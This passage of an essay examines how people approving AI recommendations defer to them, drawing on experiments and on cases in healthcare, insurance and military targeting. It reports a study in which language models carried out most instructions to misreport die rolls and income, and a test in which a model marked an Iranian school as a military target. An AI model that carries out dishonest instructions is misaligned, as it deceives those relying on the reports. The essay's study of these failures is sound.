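The 80% figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were ones people tend to give anyway, and those who consulted it may have been the ones who were stuck. The comparison with people who worked alone is more reliable because participants were assigned to the groups at random. On questions the chatbot got wrong, people with access to it gave about 14 fewer correct answers per 100 than people who worked alone. They consulted it on 53% of those questions, so if it made no difference when they didn't consult it, they lost about 27 correct answers per 100 consultations, which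 is still a large effect for optional advice.

The chatbot was wrong about half the time, but people who had it still averaged about 51% correct, slightly more than those who worked alone. If people kept consulting and following it at the same rates, having it would help as long as it was right on more than about 36% of these questions. Relying on it this way is reasonable for someone who just wants more right answers, but not good enough for an approver, because an employer or hospital appoints an approver to catch the machine's errors. Participants with the chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at an average of 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those without it.

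Shaw and Nave call what they found "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts the machine's answer with hardly any scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which someone hands over part of a task, such as a long multiplication, but keeps thinking about the problem. The experiment recorded people's answers but not their scrutiny, so someone who checked the explanation and found it convincing would look the same as someone who never read it. The difference matters for judging the person who approved a wrong answer, although the error harms the person affected by the decision either way.

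### Moral advice

Many consequential decisions involve moral questions, whose answers can't be checked with arithmetic as the price of the ball can. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it in various wordings whether to sacrifice one life to save five, and it argued sometimes for and sometimes against. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), they showed these answers to people who then judged a dilemma of that kind. Of 1,851 recruits, they analysed the responses of the 767 who correctly identified the advice and its source.

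In the "bridge" version of the trolley problem, the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people is to push a stranger off a bridge into its path. Among participants who read ChatGPT's argument for the sacrifice, 63% thought pushing him was right, compared with 25% of those who read its argument against. Eighty percent of participants said they would have judged the same way without advice. But the judgments participants thought they would have made alone also depended on which advice they had read, so they seem to have underestimated its influence.

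ChatGPT's advice influenced people even when it came without an argument. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, repeated the bridge experiment with 1,269 people and removed the arguments for some of them. When ChatGPT gave an argument, 70% approved of pushing the stranger if it advised doing so and 27% if it advised against. With a bare recommendation, the figures were 77% and 23%. Advice that the researchers attributed to a human moral adviser had about the same effect. The researchers suggest that people in a painful dilemma welcome almost any advice as a way out, so it may matter little that the adviser is a machine.

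*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) did not reproduce the bridge result. It tested 1,814 people in Japan on four problems, with new advice from GPT-4. The advice shifted judgments about diverting the trolley with a switch but had no detectable effect in the bridge version. Each condition had only about 110 people, so the experiment could have missed a small effect, but it is very unlikely to have missed a gap of nearly forty points. Ikeda thinks that advice may have little influence on judgments based on strong negative feelings. Advice did affect a choice closer to an ordinary consequential decision, between a male surgeon with 20 years' experience and a female surgeon with 30.

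A model with a consistent moral outlook could push everyone the same way, whereas inconsistent advice pushes people in different directions. In an experiment in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), people who had interacted with a model that favoured moral rules ended up more inclined towards rules than a control group, by about 0.8 standard deviations. Those whose model favoured good outcomes ended up more inclined towards outcomes, by about 0.7. An insurer that chose its model's outlook could therefore also influence the reviewers who are supposed to check the model.

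### Letting the machine cheat

People may also accept a machine's decision because it suits them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. When they reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest.

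Other participants had a machine report the rolls for them. About 75% were honest when they had to write an exact rule for each roll, and about 50% when they trained the machine by choosing one of three sets of examples. When they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15% were honest. Köbis and colleagues think that vaguer instructions make cheating easier because people never have to state the lie explicitly.

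The 15% figure makes participants seem more dishonest than they were. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so someone who set it at random would have counted as a cheat six times out of seven. But the main results also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the numbers reported, without classifying anyone as honest or dishonest.

People then wrote instructions in ordinary language for human and machine agents. In the die game, they were not noticeably more likely to ask machines to cheat than to ask humans. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. Four language models, all since superseded, carried out about 95% of such instructions in the die game and 60% in a task that involved declaring income for tax. An explicit ban on misreporting, placed at the end of the user's instructions,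 reduced the models' cheating more than a general reminder about honesty did.

This suggests a problem that premise 5 doesn't cover. A manager who wants clerks to reject valid claims has to tell them to, and some may disobey. If she sets a model to "control costs" instead, she never has to give that order and nobody has to carry it out. An approver with a savings target may then accept a bad rejection because it helps him meet the target, even if he doesn't particularly trust the model.

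### Ignoring good advice

People can also defer too little. *Algorithm aversion* is a reluctance to rely on algorithms even when they clearly do better than people. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) contrasts it with *algorithm appreciation*, in which people follow the same advice more readily when it comes from an algorithm than from a person. In the classic study of aversion, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if a human forecaster makes more.

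*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found that consumers were slightly averse to AI on average, responding to it 0.21 standard deviations less favorably than to the alternative. If responses follow a bell curve, the typical response to AI would rank at about the 42nd percentile of responses to the alternative, so the two overlap heavily. Another meta-analysis, of more than 160 studies, suggests that people prefer AI if they think it is more capable than humans and the task does not need tailoring to an individual, according to MIT Sloan. They might therefore welcome a machine's sales forecast but object to a machine reading their appeal letter.

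These findings are compatible with automation bias, because people can follow a system they dislike. A recruiter may complain about the ranking software and still approve every list it produces.

Still, some people do leave good advice unused. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 170 of 485 participants opened the chatbot at most once. In their third, unpaid participants who hardly used the chatbot got 48% of questions right when it had the correct answer, while regular users got 77%. Participants chose how much to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Someone who resists a good system can do more harm than someone who accepts everything, as the example of the approver who rejects recommendations at random shows. Premise 5 is therefore too narrow, because it covers only deference, when what matters is whether approvers can tell good recommendations from bad ones.

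### What makes people defer more or less

The evidence on whether time pressure makes people defer more is mixed. In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave half the participants thirty seconds per question. Without the chatbot, the time limit lowered the share of correct answers from 46.9% to 32.6%. But the hurried participants consulted the chatbot slightly less often than the others, and when it was wrong they followed it about as often (72.3% against 74.6%). Time pressure may therefore do harm mainly by making people worse at solving the problem themselves. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, notes that other research on time pressure is also inconclusive and that the effect may depend on the task.

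The effort of disagreeing seems to matter more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested labels for data. They corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra work or when they viewed AI more favourably. Much approval software also makes disagreeing harder, by letting users accept a recommendation with one click but requiring a written justification to reject it.

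People over-rely on machine advice more when their workload is heavy, and also when the system is more accurate. Suppose a proper check takes five minutes. If the model errs in 3% of cases, a reviewer who catches every error finds one, on average, in just under three hours of checking. If it errs in 0.5% of cases, she finds one in about seventeen hours, while her other work piles up. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained over-reliance on machines by how people allocate limited attention. On that view, a reviewer who is neither lazy nor especially trusting may still over-rely on the model because she has learned that her attention usually does more good elsewhere.

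People who trust their own judgment more than the machine's are less likely to follow its advice, and algorithm aversion is often stronger among experts. Experts therefore reject some bad advice but also some good advice. Experiments on clinicians also find automation bias, so experts can still defer too much. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who did better on a short reasoning test followed wrong advice less often, while those who said they trusted AI followed it more often.

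The best evidence that deference can change comes from their third experiment, with 450 people. Half earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each question whether they had been right.

| When people consulted the chatbot | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed it when it was right | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Rejected it when it was wrong | 20.0% | 42.3% |

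People became more selective, not just more suspicious. This differs from the classic finding on aversion, because participants saw the chatbot fail and still followed its good answers. But they also accepted more than half of its wrong answers. The experiment changed payment and feedback together, so it cannot show which helped. If it was the feedback, many approvers will not benefit, because they don't get any. A recruiter, for example, never learns that a rejected applicant would have been excellent.

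### Explanations, confidence figures and warnings

A machine's explanations can reduce over-reliance or make it worse. *Trusting the Tool* summarises earlier research which found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the machine's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. Suppose Cora recommends refusing the physiotherapy because "the injury predates the policy (accident report, page 7)". A clerk can turn to page 7 and see that Cora misread the date. If Cora instead writes two fluent paragraphs about the terms of the policy, the clerk has more to read and nothing obvious to check. *PaperTrail* (2026) reviews similar research, in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but sources they could verify reduced over-reliance on wrong ones.

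A recent test on parole decisions found no clear evidence that explaining an AI system's fairness reduces automation bias. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) compared how often 48 participants agreed with the system with and without such explanations. Agreement was 56.6% with them and 58.9% without, a difference that could easily be chance. With so few participants, the experiment could not rule out a reduction of about six points. It also counted agreement whether or not the system was right, so the average might have hardly changed even if explanations had led people to accept more good recommendations and fewer bad ones.

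Confidence figures can help only if the machine is less confident when it is wrong. *PaperTrail* reviews some studies in which showing uncertainty reduced over-reliance and highlighting low-confidence passages helped people catch errors. In another study it reviews, marking uncertainty word by word or withholding the direct answer also reduced over-reliance, but often slowed people down and did not reliably improve their judgment of when to rely on the machine. People can become warier of everything the machine produces, including what it gets right.

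The same study found that a simple disclaimer that stays on the screen can be effective. Merely telling people their adviser is a machine may be much less effective. In both of Krügel and colleagues' experiments, advice had about the same influence whether people thought it came from ChatGPT or from a human.

A more demanding approach is to make people decide before they see the recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance, presumably because people can then compare the machine's view with their own. It also uses up much of the time the machine was supposed to save, and people may soon abandon their first judgment. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), 32% of participants reversed their judgment of the switch dilemma after receiving a counterargument from a language model, and 37% did so in the bridge version. The counterargument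 may have given some of them good reason to change their minds, but the reversals alone do not show whether participants were persuaded or simply gave way.

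## Medical treatment and insurance coverage

Clinicians should be harder to mislead than most people who approve AI decisions. They train for years, can lose their licences, and, unlike recruiters, often find out what happened to the people they made decisions about. In most medical uses of AI, a clinician still signs the decision, but some systems leave her much more to decide than others.

| Decision | What the software supplies | Who signs |
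|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | A suggested diagnosis, or marks on a scan | The treating doctor |
| Triage | A priority, or a score that determines how many people look at a scan | A nurse or radiologist |
| Prescribing | A proposal to renew or prescribe a drug | A doctor, though in some plans only by name |
| Insurance coverage | An estimate of how much care a patient will need | The insurer's medical director |

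### When the advice is wrong

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested whether doctors catch a language model's mistakes. The researchers randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan to two groups and gave them 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For one group, the researchers had planted mistakes in three of the six recommendations.

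Doctors who received sound recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those whose recommendations contained planted mistakes scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 21. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without planted mistakes, the mistakes lowered scores by about 28 points on the other three.

That is a large effect on people who had just learned how to use these systems. But both groups had AI advice, so the trial does not show that the doctors would have done better alone. A real model would presumably be wrong in far fewer than half the cases. If it made such a mistake in one case in twenty, the average loss would be 1.4 points. A small benefit in the other nineteen could offset that loss, though the doctor would still have failed to protect the twentieth patient from the error.

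Earlier experiments found the same weakness with other kinds of AI. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves and made twelve of them wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced managed 82% and 46%, so experience helped but still left them wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was. (These figures do not show how many of the same mammograms they would have got right with no suggestion at all.)

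Jabbour and colleagues (2023) did measure unaided performance, asking 457 hospital clinicians in the United States why patients in written cases could not breathe properly. Unaided, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. An ordinary model's predictions raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while predictions from deliberately biased models, such as one that favoured pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3. When the researchers added images showing what the biased models had relied on, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the unaided level, and the apparent improvement over the biased predictions alone could easily be chance. On these figures, a hospital's clinicians would do better without a model that behaved like the biased ones for more than about a fifth of patients.

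Relying on AI may also weaken the skills doctors need to check it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to flag possible growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before the centres introduced it, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% among patients examined without AI.

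The decline may have other causes. The study covers 795 colonoscopies from before the software was introduced and nearly 1,400 from after, so the doctors may have been busier. With the software, they found adenomas in only about 25% of patients, which is lower than the rate before it was introduced and hard to explain by lost skill alone. But if even part of the decline comes from reliance on AI, a hospital cannot assume that its approvers will be as good at catching errors in five years as they are now.

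### Trials in which AI helped

The best evidence of benefit comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening or to screening with AI, which scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read only the mammograms that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. According to results published in 2025, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without AI, with 44% fewer readings and hardly any more false alarms.

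Finding more cancers does not always help patients, since some would never have caused trouble. The number of cancers found between screenings therefore mattered, because these are often the dangerous ones that screening missed. In the final results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, there were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the results were enough for the researchers to conclude that the AI procedure was no worse. Dratsch's findings and the Swedish ones are compatible, because people can defer too much to a system and still do better with it on average.

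Korom and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and the Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health, compared 39,849 visits with and without a tool that reads clinicians' notes as they work and warns them about likely mistakes. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Patients did not report clearly better outcomes, and OpenAI supplied the model, so an independent replication would be useful. Clinicians have usually formed a view before the software comments on it, which is an attraction of the design.

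In some tests, an AI model scores higher alone than doctors who use it. In a trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues found that doctors who could use GPT-4o scored about 71% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 43% for doctors who had only their usual resources. GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. But when Goh and colleagues (2025) tested 92 American doctors on decisions about treatment, GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points, to about the level of the model alone.

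The Pakistani result weakens the case for requiring a doctor to approve every diagnosis, since the doctors seem to have rejected a lot of good advice. They did outperform the model in 31% of cases, and ideally they would decide those, but someone would have to identify those cases in advance. Both trials also used written cases, in which someone had already examined the patient and noted what mattered, whereas a doctor in a clinic has to notice signs such as sweating. An insurance reviewer, however, decides from a file much as the model does, so these results may apply better to coverage than to care.

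### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah plans to allow some prescriptions without a doctor's prior approval. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend state rules for companies that want to test AI, and Doctronic has used such a suspension to automate the renewal of about 190 common drugs, including birth control and psychiatric medication. Federal law does not allow automated renewal either, but the US drug regulator has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

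A patient proves her identity and photographs the label on her medicine. The software checks a prescription database and asks her about side effects, other drugs and whether the medicine still works. It can then propose a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, or pass the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a treatment, change a dose or renew controlled drugs.

Utah's pilot program for AI prescription renewals has so far required doctors' approval, although Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* described it in January as working without a physician's involvement. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) divides the pilot into three phases. In the first, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, doctors review renewals soon afterwards, and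 in the third they check a random sample. In October 2026, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that a doctor still had to approve each renewal.

Eleven of the fourteen members of the state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot's suspension in April. The state refused, because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That reason addresses the board's concern only for the first phase. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the state later dropped two drugs from the list.

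Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months. For every 1,000 requests, the software proposed 720 renewals. The first doctor to review them accepted about 655 and asked for more information about the other 65. The software referred the remaining 280 requests to doctors, who judged about 87 of those referrals too cautious.

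The state also reports that at least one of two doctors accepted 97% of the proposed renewals. This method of review favored the software, because the second doctor saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so her opinion could raise the rate but not lower it. Also showing her some of the renewals that the first doctor had accepted would be more informative.

Like any agreement rate, the 91% for the first doctor does not measure how well the reviewers catch dangerous renewals. The reviewers also work for Doctronic and see the software's proposal. Planting mistakes, as Qazi and colleagues did, would help test this. The state has started an independent review.

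An initial review may also be too short to reveal rare errors. Becker's Hospital Review reports that doctors check the first 250 prescription renewals in each class of drugs before the software can handle that class alone. If the software made a serious mistake in one renewal in 1,000, there would be about a 78% chance (0.999²⁵⁰) that none of the first 250 contained one.

Since 5 October 2026, an app from Nolla Health has been able to choose a first prescription for adults with mild or moderate acne, using photographs of the face, in a newer pilot that goes beyond renewals. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains that two physicians at first review each prescription before it goes out. To move past this stage, the app must agree with the reviewing physician at least 95% of the time and never miss a case that it should have stopped.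 HealthDay reports that prescriptions for the first 100 patients are reviewed in advance, those for the next 400 are reviewed weekly after the fact, and at least 10% of the rest are checked monthly. Acne creams rarely do serious harm, so this is a sensible place to start. But each prescription will carry a clinician's name, so a patient could easily assume that the clinician chose the cream, even though the app did.

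### nH Predict and the refusal of nursing care

Patients and their families sued the insurer UnitedHealth in November 2023 over a program called nH Predict. The case, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, concerns Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US health programme for older people. Court papers and press reports describe a chain of four steps:

1. nH Predict compares a patient with records of earlier patients and estimates how long she will need care, for example in a nursing home after a fall.
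2. Case managers at naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, follow her progress. The health news outlet STAT reported in 2023 that managers told them to keep stays within 1% of the estimate.
3. A medical director, who is a doctor, signs any refusal of further care.
4. The patient receives a notice that coverage will end. She can appeal, pay for herself or go home.

The 1% target presumably applied to averages, but it would still have given case managers a reason to treat the estimate as a deadline. On a single stay of twenty days, 1% is about five hours either way. Someone would already have prepared the refusal by the time the file reached the medical director.

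The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth let nH Predict's estimate override the judgment of the patients' own doctors. Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. According to the complaint, the insurer stopped paying for his therapy after 19 days, and his family paid for his care until he died in 2023. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It says the program is a guide to what care a patient may need and that medical directors apply Medicare's criteria.

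The complaint also alleges that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, because patients who appeal win about nine times out of ten. The success rate of appeals does not establish the overall error rate, because the complaint estimates that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, and they probably have stronger cases than most. Out of 10,000 refusals, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, which are very little evidence about the other 9,980. However, when so few people appeal, the insurer has little chance to discover its mistakes, and many of the people it refuses are old and ill.

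A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2024, based on the insurers' own records, that in 2022 UnitedHealthcare refused 22.7% of requests for care after a hospital stay, up from 10.9% in 2020. The refusal rate rose as the company automated more of its reviews, but this doesn't show that nH Predict caused the increase.

On 13 February 2025, federal judge John Tunheim dismissed several of the plaintiffs' claims because Medicare law overrides them. He allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to proceed. UnitedHealth stated in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians make coverage decisions, so a court can examine whether the company kept that promise without deciding whether any patient needed more care. The ruling does not establish that the allegations are true. But under it, the contract claim depends on whether a human or the program made the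 decisions, and a signature alone may not be enough to show which one did.

### Who gets the kidney

Choosing which patient gets a scarce treatment depends even more on values. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and nine language models, all since superseded, chose between two patients who needed the same kidney. In one experiment, each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and was otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission, which gives eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs.

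The people and the models agreed about the two best candidates and the two worst. For the candidates in between, the 289 people mostly gave more weight to age than to drinking, while many of the models did the opposite. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B chose the lighter drinker regardless of age or cancer history, so they would give the kidney to a 70-year-old who had had cancer before a healthy 30-year-old who drank heavily. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. People were more willing to make trade-offs, and might prefer an older patient if the younger one both drank heavily and had had cancer.

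The models were also rarely undecided. In a smaller set of 14 choices, 17.3% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% for the models. When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, people used it fairly evenly across the choices, but the models rarely did. Changing the option to "I need more information" made little difference.

Some of this contrast arises because the researchers compared many people with repeated answers from one model. A single doctor who always favoured younger patients would look as rigid as the model. Dickerson and colleagues reasonably reply that a hospital would probably put every case to the same model. If several hospitals used it, a heavy drinker might be passed over at all of them, whereas a panel of doctors might sometimes have chosen him.

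These results are hard to reconcile with *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, in which three of the same researchers found that models mostly chose between patients at random instead of penalising past drinking. That study's questions focused on whether patients were responsible for their illness, which may have made the models warier of judging them. A hospital that had read only one of these studies could have badly mispredicted how a model would choose. To satisfy premise 2b, the hospital would have to test its own model on its own questions.

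Training models on people's choices helps up to a point. Training Qwen 3 14B on 3,960 human decisions raised its accuracy in predicting new ones from 58% to 77%. The models trained this way also began to flip coins, but more than 60% of those flips were in cases where people had made a definite choice. The experiment also left out medical compatibility and other constraints that real transplant systems consider, so it provides evidence about the models' values but not about how well they would run a waiting list.

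### Who could answer for these decisions

A doctor who reaches her own diagnosis before consulting a model can justify it with her own reasons. If she simply adopts the model's diagnosis, others can still ask why she trusted it, but she may be unable to explain why the patient has this disease rather than another. In Swedish screening, a radiologist can answer for what she saw on a mammogram, but whoever decided that mammograms with an AI risk score of 9 need only one reader is responsible for the absence of a second.

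In the first phase of Utah's pilot, both Doctronic and the doctor who approves a renewal can answer for it. That changes if the software starts to act alone. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) preserves whatever legal remedies a harmed patient has against the company. It also protects a clinician from the state's licensing authority if she only lent her name as the prescriber. This is fair to the clinician, who would otherwise be a clear example of Elish's moral crumple zone, but the name on the prescription would not identify anyone who had considered the patient.

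Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers the software, so an injured patient might well get compensation. But TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the health law scholar Michelle Mello finds the contract unclear about the company's accountability for injuries. The American College of Physicians objects to any renewal that a physician doesn't review and take responsibility for at the time. Someone at Doctronic could be accountable for the software's general performance, though, and many patients would probably settle for that when renewing blood pressure tablets routinely.

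When an insurer ends someone's nursing care, the medical director who signed the refusal should be able to explain why the patient no longer needed care without citing an AI system's estimate as the reason. If he cannot, he is at fault for signing, but the managers who set the target and decided how many files he had to get through would be more to blame. Similarly, if a hospital let a model allocate kidneys and it chose a 70-year-old over a 30-year-old, the transplant committee would have to defend that choice to the 30-year-old's parents, and showing that the model always chooses the lighter drinker would not be enough.

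## Military targeting

An appeal can sometimes correct an insurer's wrongful refusal to pay for nursing care, but any check on a targeting decision has to come before the strike. The people a strike kills cannot appeal, and they may never have known that anyone was considering them as a target.

### Weapons that select targets and software that suggests them

An *autonomous weapon* selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the particular strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that such a weapon need not look like a robot or use AI. Israel's Harpy, a drone from around 1990, circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives at it. The officer who launches a Harpy knows that it will attack a radar, but not necessarily which one or when. A drone is not autonomous if a remote pilot picks the target and fires.

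A *decision-support system* suggests targets for a person to approve. An article in War on the Rocks argues that these systems are new because, unlike most earlier weapons, they affect the decision about what to attack. A homing missile, for example, carries out a decision that a person has already made. If officers approve nearly everything the system suggests, they have delegated the choice of targets, even if none of their weapons is autonomous.

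### From sensor data to strike

The American process for a fixed target, such as a naval base, seems to go roughly as follows. Most of the steps come from Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

1. Satellites, drones, radar and intercepted messages supply data. Analysts identify a site and enter it in a database. They can leave a site out or correct its entry later.
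2. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, keeps a list of possible targets that it has built up over decades. Military lawyers scrutinise the list, and staff would remove a site if they knew it was a school.
3. Software combines the data, suggests and ranks targets, and proposes weapons. Planners can reject a suggestion.
4. Officers can order a check of the intelligence behind a target. This step, called vetting, is optional.
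5. In the last day or two, reviewers look over the targets again. If something looks odd, they can ask for software to compare new satellite pictures with old ones.
6. A commander decides whether to strike, and can refuse. In British doctrine, a legal adviser first answers whether the strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser whether it would be wise.
7. A crew launches the weapon. They could refuse an obviously unlawful order, but a crew that fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates will seldom see a reason to.

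Many people can refuse a strike, but their reviews are not independent because they mostly rely on the same records. If five reviewers each caught 80% of mistakes independently, only about one mistake in 3,000 would get past all of them (0.2⁵). But if a database wrongly lists a building as a naval facility, the fifth reviewer has little more reason to doubt it than the first. The software can also limit what everyone sees, and a commander cannot choose an option or notice a warning that it doesn't display.

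### Maven and Claude in the Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. American planners used the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by the data company Palantir. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), the system combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals on one screen, classifies targets and recommends weapons. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

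Maven also included Anthropic's language model Claude, though reports differ about what Claude did. Military Times says it ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest. Albergotti describes a more modest role, scanning and summarising documents. Even a model that only summarises files can affect a targeting decision, for instance if its summary omits a mention of a school.

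War on the Rocks calculates that 1,000 strikes in a day leave about 86 seconds for each decision, which assumes that one person makes them all one after another. If 50 teams shared the work, each could spend 72 minutes on a target. Reviewers could also have examined many of the targets long before the war, so the figure does not show that anyone rushed. But such a campaign would need many reviewers. If a proper final review takes an hour, 1,000 targets need 125 people working eight hours each. The Decoder cites a Wall Street Journal report which warned that human review was underfunded.

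### The school in Minab

The Associated Press (2026) established from videos, interviews and other evidence that at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first morning of the war. Counts of the dead range from just over 150 to 182, and most were children. The school had its own website and stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base. It had once been inside the base's perimeter, but a wall had separated the two since at least 2016.

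There is also strong evidence that the Americans relied on old intelligence. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, an analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool, but the tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Three sources told CNN that staff had also ignored alerts in the targeting platform telling them to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

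AI's role is disputed. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compiled and reviewed the target list. In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had found an over-reliance on AI as well as flawed intelligence and outdated images, and that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven when selecting targets. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. These accounts may be compatible. Some people could have left a wrong entry in the database, and others could then have trusted it too much because it appeared on a modern screen beside a recommended weapon.

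Nobody outside the investigation can yet tell how much the software mattered. It is unclear whether anyone ordered the optional vetting or what Maven contributed to the choice of this building. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role Claude had played (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a person made the final decision, but he has not published evidence. The Pentagon's report could answer some of these questions, but in October The Straits Times reported that officials had nearly finished it months earlier and planned to withhold it until after the November midterms (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*).

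Machine learning is not the main reason the parents in Minab have no answer yet. Several named offices kept the database, reviewed the list and ordered the strike, and they could explain what they did. The laws of war require all feasible precautions with or without AI, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take them.

Albergotti adds that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since comparing satellite images or searching the internet could have revealed the school. A later test by Vals, an AI evaluation company, gives some reason to doubt this. Vals gave several models satellite photographs of the site from 2024 and 2025 and asked them to mark military targets. Claude Opus 5.5 did worst, marking the school in 69% of trials in which the researchers had told it the images were real, according to International Business Times UK's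 *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. Anthropic called the results unacceptable and said its rules forbid this use. The test does not show that any of these models contributed to the strike. It also does not entirely refute Albergotti, because he had in mind software that looks for changes or searches public records, which is a different task from recognising a school from above. But a military that added a language model as a safeguard would first have to test it on cases like this one.

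### Lavender

The best-known earlier case comes from Gaza. In April 2024, drawing on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the army had used a system called Lavender to identify suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, similar to the risk scores used for defendants and patients. At its peak, it had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants.

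The officers said that the army approved the general use of Lavender's lists after checking a sample and finding it about 90% accurate. One of them then spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. Because the list was supposed to contain only men, this check could catch women marked by mistake. It could not catch men such as policemen or rescue workers whose phone use resembled a militant's, an error the officers described as typical. If the 10% error rate held for all 37,000 people marked, about 3,700 of them were not militants. At 20 seconds each, one officer could have approved the whole list in about five working weeks.

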